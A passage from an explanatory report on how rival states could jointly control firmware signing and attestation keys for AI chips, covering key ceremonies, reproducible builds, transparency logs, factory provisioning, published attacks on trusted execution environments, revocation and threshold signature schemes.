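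A government might not need the officers to carry out such an order either. The policy requires each site to store every component needed to activate an HSM and use the key, and each HSM contains the whole root key. Both sites are in the United States. A government that seized one of them would have the HSMs, the cards and the PIN once it broke the locks on a few metal boxes. The officers could raise the alarm, and other countries might stop trusting the key. That risk deters a country that benefits from a single global internet, but it may not be enough in a crisis over an arms agreement.

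The officers also do not represent governments. They are volunteers chosen for their standing in the technical community, and PTI can replace them. PTI and ICANN alone appoint the committee that writes the rules, and the committee can put amendments into effect as soon as it publishes them. States sharing a firmware signing key would need to make rule changes subject to the quorum's approval, because otherwise whoever could rewrite the rules could remove the other signers' power to refuse.

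Even a perfect ceremony controls only part of what resolvers accept, because the officers approve Verisign's zone key for a quarter and Verisign then signs each new version of the root zone without them. This works for the DNS because the root zone file is short and public, so anyone can notice a wrong entry. If several states jointly approved a vendor's key and let the vendor sign firmware with it, the vendor alone would control which firmware was signed. To share control over chip firmware, the quorum would have to sign each release itself.

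The root key is an ordinary 2,048-bit RSA key, so splitting it into threshold shares held in several countries would not require new resolvers. The holders would have to generate a new key, because the existing one has already been stored whole in ICANN's hardware security modules, and introduce it through a normal rollover.

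## Making sure the signers know what they sign, 2013 to 2026

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, including 401,347 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, call it the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Bybit's wallet required at least three authorised people to approve a transfer. They approved this one because the attackers had altered what they saw on their screens. According to *Communications of the ACM*, the signers did not check the full details on the separate devices that held their keys, and the FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, which works for the North Korean government.

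The three approvals amounted to one check, since every signer relied on the same false display. Officials who share a firmware signing key could easily end up in the same position. Nobody can read a firmware file's machine code at a signing ceremony, and a screen can show little more than the file's hash. If the officials accept the vendor's word about what the file does, the vendor still decides what the chips run, however many states sign. Each state therefore needs to examine the firmware beforehand and compute the hash on its own equipment. At the ceremony, its official has to confirm that the hardware security module (HSM) is signing that hash.

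### From source code to an identical file

Programmers write firmware as source code, which other programmers can read. A program called a compiler turns this into the binary file that the chip runs. Reviewing the source is of little use if the vendor can then submit a binary made from something else. Reviewers can check for this by compiling the source again and comparing the hashes, but only if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. An ordinary build often produces a slightly different file each time, for example because the compiler records the date.

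States could use one as follows.

1. The vendor sends every state the source code, the exact compiler and the build settings. It publishes a hash of its own binary but holds the binary back.
2. Each state's experts review the source, concentrating on what has changed since the last release.
3. Each state compiles the source on its own machines. It commits to the result by publishing a hash of the file together with a secret random number.
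4. When all the states have committed, they reveal their files' hashes and random numbers and compare the results with the vendor's.
5. Each official takes the agreed hash to the key ceremony.

The random number in step 3 matters because a state without a laboratory could otherwise copy the vendor's published hash and claim to have done the work.

Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues (2017), in *CHAINIAC*, tested automatic rebuilding on 127 packages from Debian, a free operating system. They compared the hash of each result with the one Debian had published, and 20 did not match. At the time, Debian claimed that 90% of the packages in its testing version were reproducible, so mismatches could be common even in a project that had worked hard to prevent them. Computing time was a smaller problem, since most packages took less than three minutes to build. The Tor web browser took 32 hours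 on a laptop, which would inconvenience a user but hardly a government.

Matching hashes do not rule out a bad compiler. If every state's compiler inserts the same hidden function, the states will all get the same compromised file, so they have to examine the compiler as well. Nikitin and colleagues acknowledge that even honest and competent developers may not notice a backdoor in the source code if it is disguised as an ordinary bug.

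### Two matching hashes and one that differs

Suppose states A, B and C share a firmware signing key under a 2-of-3 rule, and the vendor proposes version 12. A and B both get a file whose hash begins with 7c4e, which matches the vendor's hash. C gets a file whose hash begins with e19b.

A and B can each conclude that the vendor's file came from the source they reviewed, unless the compiler added something. They can't conclude that the source is harmless or that C is lying. C knows only that its source, tools or settings differed from the vendor's, or that its machine made an error. C can't prove that the vendor's file is malicious, but it has no good reason to sign it.

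The easiest next step is for the states to compare hashes of their source packages. If C's is different, the vendor has to explain why it sent C a different package. If the packages match, C gives A and B a complete copy of its build system, and they repeat the build on their own machines.

If they also get e19b, the cause is in the tools or settings, and engineers can compare the two files byte by byte. If the only difference is a date, the vendor corrects the build instructions and everyone starts again. A different instruction in the routine that counts computations would be much more serious. All three states would have to stop and find out which compiler had produced it, and the fault could be in the one that A and B used.

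If A and B get 7c4e on C's system, C either made an error or invented the mismatch to delay the release. An invented mismatch would be hard to keep up for long, because C would have to hand over a system that produced e19b.

A and B have enough shares to sign without C. If they sign at once, they ignore the only warning from the check, but if they wait indefinitely, they give C the veto that the 2-of-3 rule was meant to prevent. A sensible treaty might set a waiting period, shorter for urgent repairs, and end it if C does not hand over its build system.

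### Source code that a vendor will not publish

This procedure requires the vendor to show its source code to several governments, and most chip vendors treat that code as a trade secret. Nikitin and colleagues suggest that a company could show it only to selected build verifiers who sign non-disclosure agreements. That could work with commercial laboratories, which a court can punish for breaking an agreement. It seems less likely to work with a rival state's experts, because searching code for backdoors is much the same as searching it for flaws to exploit, and a lawsuit against a foreign intelligence service would probably fail.

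The vendor could instead let experts read and compile the code in a guarded room. The experts would need to bring their own computers, since a result from the vendor's computer would prove little, and leave them behind.

Another possibility is to publish the binaries and only part of the source. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* takes this approach for the servers that handle AI requests from iPhones. Apple promises to publish every production software image, including unencrypted low-level start-up firmware, but only some of the security-critical source code. Analysing a binary is slow, specialised work, but the analyst examines the file the machine runs and doesn't have to trust the compiler.

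Petrie and Aarne propose reducing the amount of code in dispute by putting the treaty checks on a small separate processor with an open-source design. The main AI chip's design could then stay secret. This seems the most promising answer for new hardware, though neither open source nor a matching hash would reveal a fault in the chip itself.

### A public list of signed files

Reviews and builds cover only the files that the signers bring to a ceremony, so they would not reveal a second file signed in secret. The 2018 talk *Contours for binary transparency* (diyhpl.us) cites the example of Flame, spyware that infected computers through Windows Update in 2012 using a rogue Microsoft signing certificate, without Microsoft's knowledge.

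A transparency log is meant to expose such files. It is a public list whose operator can add entries but cannot remove or change any without detection. In 2013, engineers at Google published Certificate Transparency, a specification for logs of website certificates. In *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017), Hof and Carle applied the idea to software updates and combined it with reproducible builds and a guarantee that the source code would remain available.

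Most logs use a Merkle tree, which summarises a whole list in one hash. Suppose a log has four entries with hashes *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h*<sub>4</sub>. The operator hashes *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> together to get *h*<sub>12</sub>, does the same with the other two to get *h*<sub>34</sub>, and hashes those results together to get the root, which it signs and publishes. To prove that the third file is on the list, the operator supplies *h*<sub>4</sub> and *h*<sub>12</sub> as an inclusion proof. The checker hashes the file, combines the result with *h*<sub>4</sub> and then with *h*<sub>12</sub>, and compares the final hash with the root. An inclusion proof needs two hashes for four entries and about 20 for a million.

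When the operator adds a fifth entry, the new root is the hash of the old root and *h*<sub>5</sub>. Anyone who kept the old root can repeat this calculation and confirm that the first four entries are unchanged.

Either an auditor or the chip can check firmware against the log. An auditor can look up the hash from a chip's attestation, which requires no change to the chip. But the auditor learns only what the chip is running when it attests, so a state might load a secretly signed version between checks and restore the logged one before the next. A stronger arrangement is for the chip to require an inclusion proof before it runs new firmware. The vendor can deliver the proof with the firmware, so the chip doesn't need a network connection. Like a list of separate signatures, this arrangement requires extra code in the root of trust.

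### Witnesses for the log

A dishonest operator could keep two lists, one public and one containing the secret firmware, and show the second only to certain chips. Each list would look consistent to someone who never saw the other. Preventing this requires outsiders, called witnesses, who remember the last root they saw and sign a new root only if its list extends the old one.

Syta, Tamas and colleagues built CoSi, a system that lets very large groups of witnesses cosign statements (*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, 2015). Whoever holds the signing key sends each statement to the witnesses and collects their signatures, which CoSi compresses into one short signature. The recipient rejects any statement that too few witnesses have signed. Someone who steals the signing key must therefore also corrupt many witnesses, or show them the forged statement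 and risk discovery. Syta and colleagues suggested that the operators of top-level domains could witness signatures on the DNS root zone.

In tests by Syta and colleagues, collecting signatures from 8,192 witnesses took slightly more than two seconds on average. The largest test had 33,825 witnesses. The witnesses were programs running on at most 32 machines with artificial network delays, not independent organisations. A treaty among five states would not need so many. Syta and colleagues found that a plain list of separate signatures was faster for small groups and became impractical only beyond about 256 witnesses.

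CHAINIAC added checks on what the group signs. A minimum number of developers must approve a release, and some of the witnesses rebuild it from source before the group signs it into a log. This took about five minutes per package on average, mostly for compiling. Nikitin and colleagues tested groups of up to 127, but measured the build time on only four and extrapolated. CHAINIAC also links each release to later ones with group signatures, so a device that has been switched off for years can verify the newest release from the version it already has. That would help with AI chips stored in a warehouse, unless someone who controls their network connection withholds the newer releases.

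The threshold for witnesses must be high enough that any two groups able to sign the log share an honest member. If five states witness a log under a 3-of-5 rule, states A, B and C could sign one version of the list while C, D and E sign another, and only C would have acted dishonestly. Any two groups of *k* witnesses out of *n* have at least 2*k* − *n* members in common, which is one under a 3-of-5 rule and three under a 4-of-5 rule. If at most one state is dishonest, a 4-of-5 rule therefore ensures that both groups include an honest state, which will refuse to sign the second version. The drawback is that two states can halt the log by refusing to sign, which also halts every firmware release if the chips demand an inclusion proof.

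Requiring every witness would make matters worse. In 2025, a developer warned on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that logs signatures, that one offline device would then hold up the next release.

Deployed witness networks are far smaller than those in the experiments. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a network called ArmoredWitness, made up of 15 small devices that are kept by custodians but all depend on the reputation of one operator, Google's TrustFabric team. In April 2026 Google was also running witnesses for development and pre-release testing, and still preparing one for production. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* page likewise lists its production witness as under construction, and Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes another test service. These witnesses check only that a log grows properly. As transparency.dev points out, they can't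 verify that the firmware recorded in it is legitimate.

### Logs run by phone and cloud companies

Google has logged the official system images of its Pixel phones since October 2021, according to The Hacker News (2026). Owners can check a phone by connecting it to a computer and running a program from Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page*. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* extends logging to the company's own Android apps and some operating system modules released after 1 May 2026. It calls a signature a "certificate of origin" and a log entry a "certificate of intent", because a thief or an insider can produce a valid signature on something Google never meant to release.

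davek, in *Binaries Under Doormats*, who worked on the expansion, argues that complete logging makes it infeasible to distribute altered software covertly, even under a secret court order. That is probably right for a special version sent to one person, provided that someone checks. But a log entry shows only that a file exists. A government could order a company to put the same hidden function in the version everyone receives, and its hash would look like any other. davek notes that the messaging app Signal also uses reproducible builds, which let outsiders compare the Android app with its public source code, whereas Apple makes this impossible for iPhone apps.

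Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, makes the check automatic. An iPhone encrypts a request only for servers whose attestations match software in a public log, so a server running unlisted software cannot read the request. This is the closest commercial parallel to a rival state that rejects attestations from unlisted firmware. But Apple controls the phone, the server software and the signing key, and its rules let it take up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the image. Rival states would want to inspect firmware before it runs, since three months would be enough time for a lot of forbidden training.

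Apple designed the system around its own chips, but *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new Siri runs on NVIDIA Blackwell chips. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, told journalists that outside researchers can continuously verify the system, according to MacTechNews' *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*. Verifying the NVIDIA part would presumably also depend on firmware that NVIDIA signs.

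Microsoft runs a log that so far covers four of its own cloud services, including the log itself, and could also record firmware. The company describes the aim as "detection over prevention". The security firm IOActive reviewed the service in *Code Review & Dynamic Fuzzing of Microsoft’s Signing Transparency* (2025) and concluded that the service met its commitments, but that some of its assurances depend on hardware and system secrets.

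### Proving that nothing else was signed

A log can prove that a file is on the list, but not that the key never signed anything else. Someone could sign a file today and not use it for years. If a vendor has held the whole key, ruling out such a file seems to require evidence from every device that has ever contained the key, including backups and any copy the vendor hasn't admitted to. An HSM's log covers only the copy inside that machine, and is reliable only if the manufacturer was honest.

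With a threshold key, ruling out secret signatures requires reliable evidence only that a blocking group, *n* − *k* + 1 of the holders, took part in no other signing. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three states that trust one another can therefore rule out secret signatures without inspecting their rivals' machines. Under a 5-of-5 rule, any one state can do so by itself.

This reasoning holds only if the holders created the key without a dealer and nobody has copied their shares. A state that backed up its share carelessly might sincerely report that it had signed nothing while a thief was using the share. The reasoning also doesn't help states that lack a large enough group of holders they trust. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a state with one ally would still need convincing evidence from a third holder, which might be unwilling to open its HSM to foreign inspectors.

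The more practical course is to have chips reject firmware that lacks an inclusion proof and enough witness signatures. An unlisted file then will not run, even if it was validly signed, and nobody has to prove that no such file exists. The witnesses could still conspire to sign a secret list, so the same problem applies to their keys. But a forger would then need both *k* holders of the firmware key and enough witnesses, and the states could choose witnesses that hold no share of the firmware key.

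## Certifying each chip's attestation key, 2015 to 2026

Officials who share a firmware signing key may need to meet only a few times a year, because one signature covers every chip of a model. But attestation requires a certificate for each chip. A factory that made a million AI chips a year would need a new certificate about every 30 seconds, day and night, which is too often to hold a key ceremony for each one.

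The officials would also have less to examine. They can read and rebuild firmware before they sign it, but a public key looks like a random number, so they cannot tell by examining it whether it came from a chip or a laptop.

### AMD's three levels of keys

Intel brought attestation to its mainstream processors in 2015 with a feature called SGX, and AMD and NVIDIA later built their own systems. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to how AMD's server processors protect virtual machines, describes three levels of keys. AMD keeps a root key in hardware security modules (HSMs) and uses it only to sign one key for each processor family. The family key signs each chip's certificate. Each chip derives its device key from secrets fused into its silicon and from its firmware versions.

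A firmware update therefore gives the chip a new device key, which needs a new certificate. If a million chips each ran five firmware versions over their lives, they would need five million certificates, most of them long after the chips had left the factory.

States could take joint custody of AMD's root key fairly easily, since AMD rarely uses it. But AMD could still use the family key to certify a device key that had never been inside a chip.

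### From a blank chip to a certificate

More is public about the factory process for open designs. Caliptra is a root of trust that companies can build into their own processors, where it takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre. AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA contributed to the specification. CHIPS Alliance (2024), an open-source hardware group, publishes it along with the source code. Its *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* sets out the production sequence.

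1. A test machine moves the chip from its raw state into a test state, in which engineers can see inside it, and checks that it works.
2. The machine writes password-like codes into the chip's fuses. These codes control later changes of state.
3. The machine moves the chip into a manufacturing state and writes hashes of the public keys that will verify its firmware. The chip also receives its unique secret, a 512-bit random number, which either the chip or an outside HSM can generate.
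4. The chip derives its device key from the secret. It then outputs a certificate request, which contains the public key and an authentication code.
5. The test machine passes the request to an HSM on an isolated network. The HSM checks the code and signs the certificate.
6. The machine moves the chip into its production state, which closes ordinary debugging access. The fuses record each state, so the chip can't go back.

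The private half of the device key never leaves the chip. The fuses hold the secret in encrypted form. At power-on the hardware decrypts it, derives what it needs and erases the decrypted copy.

The authentication code in step 4 prevents someone on the line from replacing the chip's request with their own. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that the first version of Caliptra did not prevent this by itself.

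OpenTitan, an open design for security chips, uses a similar sequence. Its *Device Provisioning* lets the manufacturer choose where the secrets come from. The chip can generate them itself, or a factory machine can generate them and send them to the chip encrypted. Using the machine is much faster, but the machine will have held everything needed to imitate the chip. Rival states should insist that the chip generate its own secrets.

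| | AMD server processors | Caliptra | OpenTitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who certifies the device key | AMD | The vendor, or the owner for custom chips | The vendor |
| Where the device key is | Inside the chip | Inside the chip | Inside the chip |
| Who certifies later keys | AMD, for each firmware version | The chip, with its device key | The chip, and the owner if it wishes |
| Who signs the firmware | AMD | The vendor and the owner together | The vendor for the first stage, the owner for later ones |

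### The vendor's signature and the owner's

Caliptra's own firmware needs signatures from both the vendor and the chip's owner, such as a cloud company. At startup, the chip reads the owner's public key from the firmware file and puts a hash of that key in one of its certificates, so a remote verifier can see whose key the chip accepted. A vendor could still invent an owner and sign for it. To prevent that, the factory can burn the hash of the real owner's key into fuses, and the chip will then refuse firmware that lacks either signature.

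With those fuses set, the vendor and the owner must both sign any firmware (a 2-of-2 multi-signature), so neither can change it alone and either can block an update. If the owner is the state hosting the chips, its rivals gain nothing, because the host and the vendor could agree to sign false firmware.

The arrangement would be more useful if several states shared the owner key and a quorum had to sign. Under a 3-of-5 rule, for example, any three of five states could together produce one ordinary owner signature for the chip to verify. This would require threshold versions of Caliptra's signature algorithms, some of which are quantum-resistant. The fused hash can cover several owner keys, but this is meant to let an owner replace its key and does not make the chip require multiple approvals.

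OpenTitan would need another safeguard. According to its *Ownership Transfer*, either the previous owner or the vendor can endorse a new owner's keys, so states that held only the owner keys would have to make sure the vendor could not transfer ownership to someone else.

### A shared root and a busy factory key

States could require a quorum to authorize the factory's signing key, following the model of the DNS root. They would jointly hold a root key and use it at each ceremony to certify an issuing key, which an HSM at the factory would use for, say, a month. The production line would run much as it does now. During that month, however, whoever controlled the HSM could certify any key, just as Verisign can sign any version of the root zone.

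An HSM that counts its signatures would limit the damage. Entrust's HSMs can already cap how many times certain keys are used after each authorisation. If inspectors expected 95,000 chips in a month, the officials might authorise 96,000 certificates. The extra 1,000 would allow for some spoiled certificates, but a cheat could use up to that many.

The issuing key's short life also gives only limited protection, because the chips' certificates have to outlast it. Caliptra's certificates expire on 31 December 9999. A thief who copied an issuing key in 2027 could use it in 2035 to sign a certificate that appeared to date from 2027. To guard against this, the officials would have to supervise the destruction of each issuing key, and verifiers would have to reject any certificate missing from a list published when the certificates were issued.

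### One signature for 1,048,576 chips

If the states need such a list anyway, they can sign the list itself and do without an issuing key. This is batch signing, and it uses the same kind of hash tree as a transparency log.

1. Each chip on the line creates its device key and outputs the public half. The factory records it with the chip's model and serial number.
2. When the list has 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 entries, the factory hashes each entry. It then hashes the results in pairs, which leaves 524,288 values, pairs those to get 262,144, and continues. After 20 rounds one hash remains, the root of the tree.
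3. Every state receives the whole list and recalculates the root on its own computer. At 96 bytes each, the keys take up about 100 megabytes, and the calculation needs roughly two million hashes, which a laptop can do in seconds.
4. The officials compare their roots and sign the agreed one at a ceremony.
5. The factory prepares a proof for each chip, made up of the 20 hashes that the chip's own entry meets on the way to the root. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof takes 20 × 32 = 640 bytes.

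A verifier checks this proof as it would a log's inclusion proof, and if the computed root matches the signed one, this shows that the officials approved the key. Because anyone can copy a public key and its proof, the chip must still sign its attestation with the matching private key, or with a later key that the private key has certified.

The proof is longer than the 96-byte elliptic-curve signature on a Caliptra certificate, but much shorter than the 4,627-byte quantum-resistant alternative. The verifier needs only one copy of the ceremony signature for the whole batch. Doubling the batch would add one 32-byte hash to each proof.

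The disadvantage is that, with monthly ceremonies and steady production, a chip would wait about two weeks on average for its proof. It wouldn't have to wait at the factory, though. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, by Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, describes how a vendor can build chips for one customer, collect their certificate requests and send those to the customer, who certifies the keys when the chips arrive. A quorum could take the customer's place and sign while the chips were in transit.

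Batch signing suits Caliptra better than it suits AMD's present system. A Caliptra chip keeps its original device key and uses it to certify later keys, so one entry on a list can last for the life of the chip. AMD's chips would need a new batch after every firmware update. In either case, the programs that verify attestations would need updating to read the proofs, because they are written for ordinary certificates.

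### Keys that never came from a chip

Suppose the vendor wants a thousand keys to use on laptops. It generates them in software, gives them plausible serial numbers and scatters them through the list of a million. The officials calculate the root correctly and sign it, and the laptops can then pass as genuine chips. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, states more generally that nothing in the design of attestation prevents a manufacturer and a spy agency from producing valid attestations together for a fake device.

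The authentication codes on certificate requests offer little protection here. They prove that a request came from someone who knew a secret shared by the chip and the HSM, and a vendor that designed the chip and equipped the factory probably knows that secret. OpenTitan states that its procedure depends on a related assumption, that the company that makes the silicon does not collude with the company that packages and tests it. The two companies may work for the same vendor or answer to the same government.

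The officials therefore need evidence from the factory. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose cameras, strict access controls and a representative of each major bloc on site at all times. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every security processor, and each production line's output would go to randomly chosen test sites. Inspectors would also take about one in a thousand finished devices for much closer study, including detailed imaging of some chips.

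If *b* devices are bad and inspectors sample one in a thousand, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.999<sup>*b*</sup>.

For 1,000 bad devices this comes to 63%, the figure Aarne and Petrie give, and for 100 it is about 10%. The inspectors must also recognise the bad device once they have it, which is far from certain if its designer hid the fault well.

To catch the keys on the laptops, the inspectors would have to sample from the list, because those keys have no chips and would never turn up in a sample of finished chips. They could pick keys at random, ask the factory to present each key's chip, and watch it sign a fresh random number. If 1,000 of the 1,048,576 keys were false, a sample of 3,000 would include at least one of them about 94% of the time. The inspectors would need to choose the keys after the list was final but before the chips shipped, and open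 some of the chips to check that a real chip was doing the signing.

They could also check that the list contains no more keys than the number of chips witnesses counted passing the last test. Broken chips complicate the count, since a scrapped chip's key is a spare identity. Caliptra has a scrap state that erases a chip's secrets, and the officials could also cancel the key's entry on the list, but neither step would help if the vendor had kept a copy of the key.

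Copying is the harder problem. A vendor that supplied a chip's secret from outside could put it in a real chip and keep a second copy to use on a laptop. Checks would not reveal the copy, because the real chip would exist, the totals would match, and the chip would answer any challenge correctly. Having every chip generate its own secret prevents this, provided the designer has not made the chip's random number generator predictable.

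Caliptra offers a further defence, which CHIPS Alliance intended for buyers who worry that someone copied the chip's factory secret before delivery. The factory leaves four 8-byte fuse slots for the owner to fill with random numbers. The chip combines these numbers with the factory secret to derive a renewable key, which nobody can calculate from the factory secret alone. According to an Open Compute Project document, an operator can protect itself by issuing its own certificate for the renewable key.

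Rival states could adapt the idea by having inspectors from two blocs each fill two slots and by putting the renewable keys in the batch list instead of the factory ones. A copy held by the vendor would then be useless unless the vendor also had both blocs' numbers. Dividing the slots among four states would be weaker, because each slot holds only 64 bits, and a government that knew everything else might be able to find the last slot's number by trying every possibility.

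The inspectors would have to do this for every chip, using equipment they trusted and letting no one read the numbers as they were entered. They would also have to be sure they were dealing with the chip and not a computer imitating it. CHIPS Alliance warns that the chip's factory certificate cannot be the only evidence at this stage, because a thief with the factory secret could produce it too.

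### Device keys taken from working servers

Even with good certificates and careful witnesses, each device key remains whole inside one chip, in a building the host controls. In October 2025, researchers announced that they had extracted such keys from current server processors. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines with full trusted status. They needed direct access to the machine and equipment that cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for a similar set-up. With an extracted key, they could sign reports for unprotected programs.

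Software for protected AI work often relies on the server's processor as well as its GPU. *EnclaveX* (2026), for example, describes a system that collects a signed report from each. Chuang and colleagues did not extract a key from an NVIDIA GPU, but after defeating the processor's attestation, they could present a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They passed NVIDIA's attestation while running the AI workload unprotected.

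AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation, because its protection for virtual machines does not cover physical attacks. Intel also treats such attacks as out of scope in *TEE.fail* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change the part of its existing processors that the attack exploits.

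The companies' position is reasonable for customers who trust a cloud provider's guards and locks. It is less reasonable under a treaty, because the state that might want to cheat employs the guards.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged attestation evidence on Intel processors with a small, cheap device that takes minutes to install. Two attacks on AMD processors needed only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the root secret behind the device keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with the company's current protection for virtual machines. *Mior* (2026), by XCA, a group that has published several attacks on AMD's protections, shows that a malicious operator can forge valid attestation reports.

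According to Chuang and colleagues, some services have responded by checking a processor's location or by accepting only individual processors known to be in secure places. Neither check would reassure a rival state while the host controlled the place. The rival would need inspectors there, or an enclosure around the chips that the host could not open unnoticed.

### What revocation can repair

If the verifiers learn that someone has extracted one device key, they can stop accepting it. With batch signing, they need only a list of cancelled entries, and the officials don't have to sign the batch again. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* describes a similar option, in which chips sign their own certificates and a trusted registry lists the ones to accept. The registry's operator can drop a single chip without revoking a certificate authority, but could also add a false entry, so a quorum would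 have to control the registry too.

Caliptra is less convenient because it has no general service for revoking the certificates of renewable keys. CHIPS Alliance advises owners either to keep a list of the certificates they accept or to revoke a certificate authority higher up the chain, which would also affect other chips. Caliptra handles a leaked firmware signing key better. Its reference design has room for the hashes of 16 vendor keys, so a chip can reject a compromised key and move to the next.

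Firmware flaws need a different repair, so AMD derives a new device key for each firmware version. A thief who steals the key for version 8 cannot calculate the key for version 9, and verifiers can insist on version 9 once AMD has fixed the flaw. But the method depends on the chip's root secret, which the attack on Milan exposed. *AMD SEV-SNP* notes that an attacker with this secret can forge reports for any firmware version on an affected chip, including versions AMD has not yet written. No update can fix this, so verifiers have to either stop trusting those processors or accept them only in places they can inspect.

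For a treaty, that could mean rejecting most of a country's chips at once. A state with 100,000 affected chips would no longer be able to prove its compliance, even if it had not cheated, so its rivals might be tempted to exaggerate a flaw. Revocation therefore needs its own quorum. The states might let two of five members suspend a single chip for a few weeks, but require more members to agree, and published evidence, before revoking a whole model.

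Revocation also depends on someone noticing the theft. A report signed with a stolen key looks the same as one from the chip, and a host that extracted keys from its own machines would have no reason to disclose it. If inspectors discovered in June that a key had leaked, they could revoke it the same day, but they might never learn which reports since January came from the chip.

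## Threshold standards and quantum-resistant firmware signatures, 2020 to 2026

Every scheme for sharing a signing key is secure only if nobody can forge signatures without the key. In 2020 Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published FROST, which protects joint Schnorr signatures against the parallel-session attack without a third round of messages. But a large quantum computer could break FROST, RSA and ECDSA. Chip makers have begun to replace them for firmware with quantum-resistant signatures, whose keys are harder to split.

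### Two nonces and a binding factor

In the simple Schnorr exchange, a dishonest partner can try different announcements while an honest holder's announcement stays fixed. FROST makes each holder's contribution depend on everyone's announcements. Each holder picks two nonces instead of one, and a number called the binding factor determines how the two nonces combine.

Holders 1 and 3 from the earlier example, with shares 10 and 5 of the key 7, would sign a file as follows.

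1. Each holder announces 2 raised to each of its nonces, mod 23. Holder 1 picks 4 and 3 and announces 16 and 8. Holder 3 picks 9 and 2 and announces 6 and 4.
2. For each holder, everyone hashes the holder's number, the file and the full list of announcements. The result is that holder's binding factor. Suppose it is 2 for holder 1 and 4 for holder 3.
3. Each holder multiplies its second nonce by its binding factor and adds its first. Holder 1 gets 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Holder 3 gets 9 + 4 × 2 = 17, which leaves 6 mod 11.
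4. Anyone can compute *R* from the announcements. Holder 1 contributes 16 × 8<sup>2</sup>, which leaves 12 mod 23, and holder 3 contributes 6 × 4<sup>4</sup>, which leaves 18. Their product leaves *R* = 9.
5. Suppose the challenge is 5. Holder 1's partial signature is 10 + 5 × 7 × 10 = 360, which leaves 8 mod 11, and holder 3's is 6 + 5 × 5 × 5 = 131, which leaves 10. They add up to 18, so *s* = 7.

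The chip checks that 2<sup>7</sup> equals 9 × 13<sup>5</sup> mod 23. Both sides leave a remainder of 13, so the chip accepts the signature, which has the same form as any other Schnorr signature.

If holder 3 now changes an announcement to steer the challenge, holder 1's binding factor also changes. If that factor were 7 instead of 2, for example, holder 1's combined nonce would be 3 instead of 10. Holder 3 can no longer make the challenges from many sessions add up to a useful total, because each adjustment changes holder 1's combined nonce unpredictably.

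*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues), published as RFC 9591 in June 2024, specifies the protocol for several types of key. The nonce commitments that signers exchange in the first round don't depend on the firmware file being signed, so officials could exchange them before a signing ceremony if they kept the nonces safe until then.

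An earlier draft, IETF's *FROST* (2022), warns against computing nonces from the file by a fixed rule, as some single-signer schemes do. A dishonest partner could ask to sign the same file three times, with a different announcement each time. The honest holder would reuse the same two nonces while the binding factor and challenge changed. The partner would then have three equations in three unknowns, the two nonces and the holder's share, and could solve for the share.

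### Missing checks in threshold ECDSA software

Many chips check ECDSA signatures, which FROST cannot produce. Like DSA, ECDSA requires dividing by a secret number. To do this jointly, the key holders must multiply numbers that none of them may see. Some schemes multiply the numbers in encrypted form. In these schemes, each holder supplies its own encryption key and must prove that it generated the key correctly.

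In 2023 security researchers disclosed that several programs used in cryptocurrency wallets lacked some of these proofs. One dishonest holder could send a specially constructed key and take part in enough signatures to work out the rest of the signing key. Another program carried on after a failed signature instead of stopping, and each failure leaked a little more of the key. One holder could have stolen the money even though the wallets' rules required two or more to sign.

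Some of the faults were in the published descriptions, and others came from shortcuts programmers took. If rival states all used the same software library, one such shortcut would expose every share at once. Each state would do better to write its own program from a common specification and test it against the others, though this takes more expertise than using a smart card.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes cryptographic standards for the federal government, is now collecting threshold schemes for public analysis. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) is the final call, issued in January. By late November NIST had listed 60 preview write-ups, including FROST, several versions of threshold ECDSA and quantum-resistant schemes. Teams that gave a preview may then submit a full package with a specification, open-source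 code, test results and patent notes. NIST had not yet confirmed the deadlines.

Brandão and Peralta plan to follow the analysis with a report that may recommend further steps. Negotiators working on a treaty in the next year or two therefore could not count on a finished NIST standard for any of these schemes.

### Why firmware signatures are changing first

A large enough quantum computer could calculate an RSA or elliptic-curve private key from its public key. Splitting the private key would not prevent this, because the attacker would not need any of the shares. The public key used to verify firmware has to be available to every chip, so it is easy to obtain.

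*The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024), published by the US National Security Agency (NSA), notes that experts disagree considerably about when such a computer will exist. The NSA, a signals intelligence agency, also sets cryptographic rules for the government's national security systems. It treats firmware signatures as more urgent than most other uses because a device often can't change how it checks them. For example, a chip made in 2026 whose fixed start-up code accepts only RSA will still accept only RSA in 2036.

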